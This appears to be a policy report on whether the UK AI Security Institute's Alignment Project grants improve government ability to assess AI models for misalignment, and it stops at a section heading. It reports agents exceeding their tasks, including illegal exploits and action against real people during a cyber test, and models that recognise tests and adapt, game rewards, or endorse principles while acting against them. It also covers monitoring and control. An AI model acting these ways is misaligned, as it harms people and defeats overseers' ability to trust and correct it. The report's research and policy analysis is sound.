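# Government-funded alignment research and the capacity to assess AI models for misalignment

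## What must a government know to judge whether an AI model is misaligned?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Several governments now fund some of it. Several also want to judge for themselves whether a new model is safe, which requires officials to know much of what alignment researchers know. A government can fund a science for years and still depend on others to interpret the results, so it is an open question how much funding alignment research helps officials judge models themselves.

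### Alignment and misalignment

An AI model gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then reward some of its responses over others. Each round of reward adjusts the numbers inside the model that produce its responses, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. That behaviour is usually close to what the developers intended, but sometimes it differs.

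Suppose a phone company puts a model to work on customer complaints and trains it on how many complaints it closes each day. The company wants satisfied customers. In training, though, the fastest way to close a complaint turns out to be a link to a refund form that leads nowhere, after which most people give up and the case counts as resolved. The daily figures look excellent. Nothing in the model has broken, and nobody told it to mislead anyone; its behaviour serves the count, and the count has come apart from the thing it was supposed to stand for. This is misalignment: an AI system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend. ("Aim" here is shorthand for what the behaviour steadily brings about. An assessor does not have to settle whether the model wants anything.)

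To judge whether a model is misaligned, a government must know how the model pursues its goals as well as what those goals are. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can pursue the task its user gave it and still break into a computer system along the way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken illegal actions that exploited flaws in government websites. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, take that case as evidence that the technology itself cannot provide hard guarantees. They would focus on legislation and company self-monitoring that govern how people use AI and the consequences of that use. They base their view on several years of building a system of agents that values company shares, a fairly contained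 task. Even if they are right, someone still has to notice when a model has stepped outside the guardrails and determine whether it was a one-off fault or part of a recurring pattern.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Much government testing of AI models concerns misuse, or whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous task. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) is an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models. Researchers built a mock company network with no deliberate way in and put its design through a security review. They then switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models, to measure their full capabilities, and had the models look for a way in unaided. Both Astra models succeeded.

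A result like that is easy to understand and use. When AISI found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially better at cyber offence than anything it had tested before, ministers could put the finding straight into the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. A single success in a misuse test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure proves much less. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that readers should always check how much computing power went into the estimate.

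A misalignment assessment concerns propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the choice, rather than what it is able to do. A capability test would confirm that the complaints model can write an honest reply, but the phone company needs to know which reply it sends when no one is checking. A single run cannot show this. If a model does something seriously wrong in one out of every 10,000 runs, an assessor who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily.

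That arithmetic also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. They may not be if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, because it may then give the answers its evaluators expect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's acknowledgement that its newer models can often tell. Small inconsistencies can be enough of a clue, such as a tool that returns data no real tool would return. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much. A model that recognises a capability test could also perform below its ability, but a single strong result would still show that it has the capability, whereas good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is very weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

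An assessor cannot stage some situations without running the very risk under study. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts where a model could really go rogue and succeed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he takes controlling an advanced system's motivations to mean preventing rogue behaviour even in those contexts. The assessor therefore has to observe the model in safe settings and infer how it would behave in dangerous ones. The reliability of that inference depends on the available theory of how models carry behaviour from one setting to another.

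The same experiment can also raise both kinds of question. In August 2026 AISI reported that, in a small number of runs of one of its own cyber tests, agents had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The researchers had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a human attacker would have. The test was meant to measure an ability, but it produced evidence about a tendency. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, and was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

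Assessing a model for misalignment takes research skill because it has no established procedure like the one for measuring lead in drinking water. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who previously led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that every existing technical approach to safety still had conceptual or empirical milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it with confidence, and that many of the problems had been known for years. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) described an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. An assessor therefore has to invent a test, argue that its result will hold outside the test, and look for flaws in that argument. Much of Irving's work at AISI goes into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These arguments have to change as models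 get stronger, because a model too weak to cause severe harm needs no argument about its motives.

### The five parts of assessment capacity

Assessment capacity is a government's ability to reach its own sound judgment about a model, rather than repeat what the developer has told it. This requires people, methods, tools, access and authority to act.

A government needs people who can design an experiment of this kind and recognise a misleading result. Few people can do this, and AI companies want to hire them too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is unclear from this figure how many could lead a misalignment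 assessment. Irving thought that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the rest of AI safety, especially senior researchers.

Methods are the ways of getting from an observation to a conclusion. They cover which scenarios to use, how many times to run them and which results to compare. For example, evaluators can compare a model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs that it is a test. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, share such methods through an international network of government institutes. The network completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the accompanying meeting in Seoul, where members were still raising open questions about how to test agents.

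The tools needed are software that can run thousands of trials, simulated offices and websites realistic enough to pass as real, and a large computing budget. Since the August incident, secure containment is needed too. Tools are probably the easiest part to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation software.

The questions an assessor can investigate depend on its access to the model. An assessor with the least access uses the same chat window as the public. A developer may also provide a version without safeguards, the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts), or its internal workings and training records. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI checks its models with fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. A government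 with a copy of the finished model could attempt its own version of the fixed tests and audits, but it could learn about training and internal use only if the company let it look. Its findings must also arrive before release to inform the decision to release the model.

A government with authority to act might respond to a bad result by demanding more evidence, delaying a release or ordering a company to stop. Strictly, the power to stop a company has no bearing on the quality of a judgment, but the power to demand evidence does, because it changes what the assessor gets to see. Britain has very little of either power. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation,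 Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to stop.

### The AI Security Institute and its warning

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its researchers work for the government but have no regulatory powers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" to reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, as ADS Group's *UK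 AI Security Institute established* reported at the time. Those are mostly misuse risks, but AISI still lists alignment among its research areas. It sees models before release because companies choose to show them, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as reliance on the goodwill of the leading AI companies.

The companies' goodwill towards AISI turned out to depend on the American government. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), relaying a Politico report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to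 a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both accounts rest on press reports that the companies had not confirmed. If they are accurate, a foreign government closed AISI's access to the newest models and reopened it within about three weeks, and AISI had no legal means of objecting.

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted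 in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

If no known method ensures alignment, an official has to examine the model itself, because checking that its developer used an approved method is not enough. If evidence about today's techniques may not hold for stronger systems, each assessment will soon be out of date, and the government needs people who can do the next one.

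The directors also warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is accelerating development, and that the ability to monitor those systems could weaken at the same time. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The stronger remark that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" appears in the transcript as Burnham's own comment, although The Straits Times attributed it to the letter.

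AISI has something to gain from a government that takes such warnings seriously, but OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, had already said in September that it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reproduces the statement. Burnham's response left the voluntary arrangement in place. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

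### Three ways to get the skill

A government that lacks the skill to assess models can pay for it through grants, hiring or contracts. A grant funds research that the recipient proposes, directs and normally publishes. Hiring builds an in-house team of employed or seconded researchers who work under the government's direction. A contract pays for a service or product that the government specifies and receives.

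| | Grant | Hire | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The researcher, within a theme that the funder chooses | The government, which can change it at any time | The government, in a specification it agrees before work starts |
| Who owns the result? | Normally the researcher or university, which publishes it | The government, which decides what to publish | The government receives the agreed product; the supplier may keep the rights to its own tools |
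| Who may see confidential models? | No one, unless a developer separately agrees | Staff, on the terms their institute has settled with the developer | The supplier's staff, if the developer consents |
| Who still has the skill when the money ends? | The researcher, and to some degree anyone who reads the work | The employee, and colleagues who learned alongside | The supplier; officials keep the product and whatever they picked up while supervising |

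In practice, the three routes in the table overlap. A university researcher on secondment works under government direction for a year or two, then takes the experience back to a laboratory that may depend on grants. A contract can require the supplier to train officials or hand over its code, and a grant can include regular meetings between the researchers and the funder's own scientists. Governments also combine the routes. AISI employs its own researchers and funds alignment research outside government through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. In Britain, access to confidential models requires the developer's agreement under all three routes.

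## What did the Alignment Project pay for?

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project to applications on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million for researchers in any country. The Institute wanted more people to work on alignment, including mathematicians, economists and others who had never considered the problem. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Irving called alignment one of the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

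The Alignment Project launched with £15 million (about $20 million), a large sum for alignment research but a modest one for public science. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder in the field and Transformer's own main backer. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that joined the Project as a backer, had already committed £59 million to a single programme of its own, Safeguarded AI.

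### Who paid, and with what

Three British public bodies backed the Project from the start: AISI itself, ARIA, and UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most of the government's research money. Two Canadian bodies joined them, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and several philanthropic and venture funds.

On 27 November 2025, Irving (2025) publicly appealed for donors because his team had found about 100 very promising proposals and was £13–17 million short of what it needed. By February 2026 the coalition had raised another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three philanthropic or investment organisations joined at the same time. OpenAI's *Advancing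 independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's gift as funding more of the proposals that AISI had already vetted, with no influence over the selection.

It is hard to tell how much of the £27 million is cash. In its launch announcement, the government promised up to £5 million in AWS computing credits, listed separately from the grants, but did not say whether the headline total included them. Some partners also make their own awards under the Project's name. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian projects received their Alignment Project money through CIFAR, a Canadian research funder. The £27 million therefore looks more like the sum of a coalition's pledges than a single fund that AISI controls.

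The £27 million total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so citing it as Britain's public spending on alignment research overstates that spending. Neither AISI nor the government gives a figure for the public share in its announcements. Without OpenAI's money, the total leaves at most about £21 million from British taxpayers, or about £16 million if it also includes the full AWS credits. The true amount is probably lower, since the coalition has eleven other backers outside the British state and most of them presumably gave something.

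### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. By the 10 September deadline, applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries had sent over 800 expressions of interest.

AISI's own researchers, acting as "research sponsors", then judged each eligible proposal on five criteria. It had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team had to look capable of delivering it. "Actionable" meant that the work would have tangible outputs and a way to reach people who could use them, with some thought for the needs of industry or regulators. The sponsors and their colleagues shortlisted 101 proposals. The timetable allowed one week for this stage, so if AISI kept to it, they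 assessed more than 110 proposals a day.

Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks working with a sponsor on the budget, the plan and what AISI calls a theory of change, meaning an account of how the research would lead to the intended benefit. Sponsors could also comment on methods and point out risks. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors did not sit on the final panel, to avoid "advocacy bias", because they had helped to write the proposals. Expert reviewers assessed the full applications, a moderation board considered them, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

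Sixty projects won funding, a success rate of about 7.5%. Only about one in eight applicants made the shortlist, but nearly 60% of shortlisted applicants received a grant. AISI's staff therefore had more influence over the mix of funded projects than the independent panel did, even though the panel reviewed the applications in much greater depth.

The winners also came from fewer countries than the applicants. They came from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

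One grant raises a question about conflicts of interest. It went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom UK AISI lists among the expert advisers who guide the Project's direction and research focus. AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. Advising on the Project's direction is a different job from choosing its grantees, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision. But the field is small, so the people best able to advise such a fund are often the people it would want to support.

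UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the amount awarded in the first round at over £27 million. Across 60 awards, that is an average of about £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. Irving's appeal in November suggests a lower average. If £15 million plus a further £13–17 million would have paid for about 100 proposals, the average proposal cost around £300,000, and 60 of them would have cost £18 million. Perhaps the more expensive proposals were more likely to be funded, or perhaps the awards include a good deal of computing credit on top of the cash.

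### An agenda about fixing models

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* poses two challenges. The first, which AISI calls AI control, is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to. A simple form of control is a second program that reads every command an agent issues and holds back the suspicious ones. This check should work whatever the agent is inclined to do. The second challenge, which AISI calls AI alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

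Neither challenge is to find out whether a particular model is misaligned. Control researchers assume that the model might be, and alignment researchers try to ensure that it is not. AISI described its interest as "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce the risk. A government could succeed at funding those without getting better at judging a model that a company shows it.

Assessment appears further down the agenda. AISI listed priority areas under the two challenges by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Information theory, cryptography, computational complexity, and the economics of games and incentives are towards the theoretical end. The areas closest to an assessor's work include making alignment problems measurable, stress-testing models, stopping them from gaming their tests, and gaining access to their internal mechanisms.

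AISI included theoretical areas partly because they bear on the problem of overseeing AI models. Complexity theorists, for example, study how a weak checker can verify the answers of a far more powerful party that it does not trust, which is close to the position of a person overseeing a model more capable than they are. Two of the Project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, have praised its pursuit of provable guarantees. An assessor with a valid proof that a system cannot behave in a certain way would not need to test it repeatedly for that behaviour. No such proof exists for today's large models, so this research is speculative and long-term. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI said it had also deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

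### How close the projects come to assessment

Seven of the 60 projects, described publicly by AISI, the grantees or their institutes, give a partial picture of the portfolio. Two mainly aim to produce tests or measurements, four focus on ways of building or training models, and one is theoretical. None is chiefly about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, although at least one would use its methods. Seven projects are too few to estimate proportions for all 60, and institutions choose which grants to publicise. Still, AISI picked three projects to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and none of them is a test.

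The project closest to assessment is in Tübingen, Germany, where the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study test awareness, its term for evaluation awareness. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead the work. They plan to release benchmarks, measurement tools, code and recipes for training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it.

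To use these tools, assessors might first train a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. Because they know the fault is there, they can check whether a probe detects it. (A probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it works and estimates, in this case, whether the model is treating its situation as a test.) They would then give an ordinary test to a model whose tendencies they do not know, and repeat it while altering the model's internal numbers to suppress the recognition. If the model behaves worse the second time, its good conduct in the first run depended partly on knowing that it was a test. This would help solve the problem that more tests of the same kind cannot solve, but the developer would have to grant access to the inside of the model.

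Bei Jiang, an Amii researcher, is working on failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Repeating a test until one appears is expensive when each run is a long task. Jiang plans to borrow statistical tools from fields that deal with rare events. Flood engineers, for instance, use the pattern of ordinary high waters in perhaps a century of records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. If a model's near misses also followed a regular pattern, an assessor could estimate the rate of serious failures without waiting to see one. Whether they would is very uncertain, because a model that deliberately avoids misbehaving under observation might produce no near misses at all. The grant is small, at $165,000 for one year with an option to extend for another.

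Linglong Kong, also at Amii, has a grant of the same size to study unwanted behavior that models learn after their developers have finished work on them, such as taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task. Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct this behavior through further training while the model is in use.

In its project, Scientist AI, LawZero is trying to design a system that is safe from the start. One part of the project tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. Another part uses one component to propose hypotheses and a second to check them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with plans of its own. A government that one day wanted to assess a model of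 this kind would find it easier to inspect than most. The work would do little to help a government assess a model that another company had built in the usual way.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The group is working on an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and plans to test it at a meaningful scale. They hope developers could then steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

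In the theoretical project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues to apply mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that people with their own interests still produce a good outcome. One strand of the project concerns memory. A developer can build a model that forgets a past meeting, which is impossible with a human negotiator, and this may allow ways of shaping the model's behaviour that have no human equivalent. The work could eventually inform the rules that a government sets for AI systems, but it is a long way from a test that officials could run.

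### A first result

The seventh project has already produced a paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project. Most of the researchers work at Arcadia Impact, and one is at Resolution, the non-profit that members of AISI's alignment team left the institute to set up.

The researchers studied alignment midtraining, a method that developers have proposed for making good behaviour carry over to new situations. Developers cannot demonstrate the right behaviour for every case a model will encounter. So after the model's general training, and before it learns from worked examples, they train it on many documents about how it should behave. They hope it will learn the principles and apply them where it has seen no example.

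The experimenters invented a world in which a model sends out trading ships. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so that the examples did not show which one the model should follow. The method worked at first. In new cases where the two conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

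The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. The charter model now followed its charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In the charter model, the 164 changed examples outweighed the 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of preparatory documents used to train it.

The most useful finding for an assessor may be that the altered charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as the unaltered one did. An assessor who only asked the two models about their principles would have rated them the same, although the altered one had largely stopped acting on those principles. Baines and colleagues also tried training that rewards the model for its choices instead of showing it examples. Under this training, the charter model often reasoned with the charter's rules, sometimes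 word for word, and then chose profit anyway, so its chain of thought was no more reliable a guide to its behavior than its conversation.

Another experiment tested rules that the models had read about in charter documents but never seen applied in the worked examples. One model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not read the documents. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading the documents helped, but a safety rule that a model follows only about half the time is not reliable.

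The paper relies on the best public understanding of the method and warns that AI companies may do it differently. The largest model tested had about 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the ship-dispatching world is much simpler than real use. The paper concludes that there is not enough public evidence to say with confidence that the method solves the core difficulties of aligning powerful systems. This result is about training and doesn't give officials a ready-made test, but it does give them a good reason to ask for evidence of behaviour when a company points to the principles it has taught its model.

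It is too early to expect many other results. AISI announced the awards only in February 2026, and it had recommended that most projects last six to 24 months. The ELLIS Institute's grant, for example, runs until about early 2028.

### What grantees receive and what they owe

Besides money, grantees may receive computing credits and help from AISI's alignment team. AISI offers them a researcher to "bounce ideas off throughout the project", which could matter a good deal to an economist or physicist new to the field. Separately, private funders may invest in companies in exchange for shares. The advertised package does not include access to unreleased models.

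AISI's grants cover the salaries of everyone who works on a project, including doctoral students and newly qualified researchers. They do not cover "training and development", because AISI expects teams to have the skills they need already. Any new expertise therefore has to come from doing the research.

Grantees report on their progress, typically in monthly calls with their sponsor. They are paid monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and submit a final report at the end. AISI may ask for part of the money back if a team fails to complete its project without a valid reason. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and advised them to check before releasing results.

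Grantees own whatever they invent, and the Project receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it and let others use it. If the Tübingen researchers build a good test for evaluation awareness, AISI can use it and could presumably share it with partner institutes. But the licence covers only the product, and a complicated test may be of little use without someone who knows how to run it and when to distrust its results.

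Neither the application guidance nor AISI's answers to applicants requires grantees to help the institute assess models. Grantees do not have to train officials, advise on a particular model or make themselves available in an emergency. Individual funding agreements could add such conditions, but AISI did not advertise any. This is normal for a grant, but any help with assessment therefore depends on goodwill, the monthly calls, and officials having time to read what the grantees write.

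### The missing second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government promised a second round that summer, but it does not seem to have opened. According to the Project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run further academic grant programmes.

AISI has given no reason there. The cause may have been money, staff departures or something else. If the first round awarded over £27 million, it used up all the money the coalition had announced, and a second would have needed new pledges. The announcement of Resolution names Irving and others from the alignment team that ran the fund among its founders, though Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he left for family reasons. Researchers who prepared for a summer deadline had nothing to apply to, which makes it harder to persuade people from other disciplines to move into the field.

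### AISI's other grants

AISI's first grant scheme, before the Alignment Project, was the Systemic Safety Grants, which it first announced at the AI summit in Seoul. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the whole scheme cost at most £4 million. The scheme funds research on protecting hospitals, financial markets, transport and other critical systems from the effects of AI, which has little to do with whether a model is misaligned.

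The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security problems, including cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Like the Alignment Project, it starts with a short application and gives a research sponsor to applicants who pass that stage. Its grants are much smaller, and only universities and non-profits may apply.

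However, its stated purpose is closer to AISI's own work. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the fund as a way to bridge the gap between the institute and academic researchers, and tells applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing". The Alignment Project's application guidance, for grants up to five times as large, does not mention this possibility.

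## How could a research grant make a government assessor more capable?

The Alignment Project's published terms do not oblige grantees to help AISI assess models, so any gain in assessment skill has to come as a by-product. Officials may learn from reading proposals or working with the researchers they fund. Grantees and their students may later take government jobs. Methods developed with the grants may become tests, and the researchers may agree to advise on hard cases. A programme could do well on one of these paths and badly on the rest, so each needs its own evidence.

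### Reading proposals

Through a funding call, officials see ideas that nobody has published yet. More than 800 teams told AISI which problems they thought important and how they would work on them. Someone who reads a large share of those proposals learns which approaches are crowded, which ones hardly anyone is trying, and who seems to understand the difficulties. For this to improve assessment, the readers must test models themselves or talk often with the people who do, and they need time to think. Nobody can have learned much from AISI's hurried first sift. Research sponsors probably learned more from the weeks they spent with the 101 shortlisted teams, including the 41 that did not win a grant.

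UK AISI reported that two parts of UK Research and Innovation led the review of over 300 applications for an earlier competition, the Systemic Safety Grants, with more than 150 outsiders involved. This saved AISI's staff a lot of reading, but it meant that people outside AISI gained most of what was learned from reviewing the applications.

Even a careful reviewer can't use everything in a grant proposal. AISI's licence covers only the work that grantees do with the Project's money, so a clever test in a rejected proposal still belongs to the applicant. Reviewers also keep much of what they learn in their heads and take it with them when they change jobs. If AISI staff could trace a new test or a change in their research plans to a particular proposal, that would be good evidence that reviewing had made them better assessors.

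### Working with grantees

Researchers leave a lot of what they know out of their papers. A paper about a probe will report how often the probe detected a planted fault. The people who built the probe may also remember that it seemed to work perfectly for a week, until they found it was responding to the length of the prompt. An assessor who plans to rely on the probe would benefit from hearing about that mistake.

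Monthly calls leave limited room for such stories. UK AISI recommended that the projects it funds directly last only four to six months, which would mean about half a dozen calls, and it made visits to grantees' laboratories optional. AISI staff have much closer contact with some researchers they do not fund through the Project. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, offers one to two hours a week of individual mentoring from AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, according to its page *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*. One mentor, Alexandra Souly, has worked on tests of models before release, so anything she learns from a trainee reaches an assessor immediately, whereas a sponsor who does not test models would have to pass it on.

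Confidentiality also limits what AISI can tell grantees. An AISI researcher who has seen a strange failure in an unreleased model may not be free to describe it to the grantee, who then keeps studying whatever version of the problem shows up in public models. A project's subject may also not match what an assessor needs to know. The sponsor of a project on mechanism design, for example, will learn mostly about mechanism design. Staff who learn from a grant may later leave, as Irving and some colleagues already have.

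A joint paper would be only weak evidence that AISI's evaluators had learned something, because the grantee may have done all the difficult parts. It would be more convincing if an evaluator could rerun the grantee's experiment on a new model without help and explain an odd result.

### Hiring grantees and their students

The most likely recruits from a funded project are its doctoral students and newly qualified researchers. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that runs a podcast on AI, that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. A professor already has a laboratory and students, and winning a grant adds another reason to stay at a university. Recruiting from funded projects therefore mainly brings in people AISI can already attract, and does little, at least for some years, to ease the shortage of people who could lead a misalignment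 assessment.

The grants are also short for training researchers, since UK AISI does not intend them to cover a four-year doctorate. Some of the grant recipients' students will not want to move to London, and others may not qualify to work with secret material. A grant might train someone who then joins a company whose models AISI wants to check.

Counting the former grantees on AISI's payroll would overstate the effect of the grants, because some of them would have applied for jobs there anyway. The 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded make a reasonable comparison group. If noticeably more people from the funded teams had gone into government assessment three years later, the grants would probably be part of the reason. The comparison would still overstate the grants' effect if the panel had picked the stronger teams, and the groups might be too small to show a difference.

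### Turning methods into tests

A government can use a method as a test only if the method addresses a question its assessors have and works outside the original experiment. Officials also need usable code and as much access to the model as the method requires. AISI aimed its fund at ways of reducing risk, so many projects will not address assessors' questions, even if they achieve their own aims.

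Delay is a problem even for projects on the right subject. By the time the ELLIS Institute's team finishes its work on evaluation awareness, companies will have replaced the models the team is studying now. AISI could shorten the wait by taking working code from the team during the project.

Publishing the tools also has a drawback. Once the ELLIS Institute releases them, every evaluator can use them, but anyone can also train a model on them. A model whose training data included a description of a test might recognise that test more easily, which is the problem the tools are meant to expose. AISI could write new, private scenarios for each assessment, but only if its staff understood the method well enough.

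Governments sometimes adopt tools from outside. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, has adopted a data format designed to make test results comparable. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members whose hosts include the University of Edinburgh, built the format. The same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody has recorded the conditions, and a common format helps with that. But a format is much easier to adopt than a method for detecting hidden tendencies, because officials can quickly see whether it works. For the Alignment Project, the equivalent success would be AISI using a grantee's method in an assessment and reaching a different judgment because of it.

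### Asking grantees for advice

Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, argues that AISI, US CAISI and the European Union's AI Office must subcontract or rely on outside expertise just to carry out their basic mandates. It raises money for groups that supply such expertise, so it has a reason to stress the need. But a misalignment assessment can involve questions about statistics, computer security or game theory, and no institute is likely to employ a leading specialist in each.

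An official who wants help must first recognise that a case is hard, then know whom to ask and what to ask them. A grant programme helps most with knowing whom to ask. The expert must also be free that week, have no conflict of interest, and have the developer's permission to see the evidence. These conditions are hard to arrange quickly. Founders Pledge notes that an American executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early access to new models. If an expert needed three weeks for a confidentiality agreement and security checks, at most nine days would remain for the work.

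AISI could settle the paperwork with a few grantees in advance and run a practice case to test the arrangement. The best evidence that it works would be a record of real consultations in which officials wrote down their own view before asking for advice, so that anyone could later see whether the advice changed it.

### Why an organisation needs research of its own

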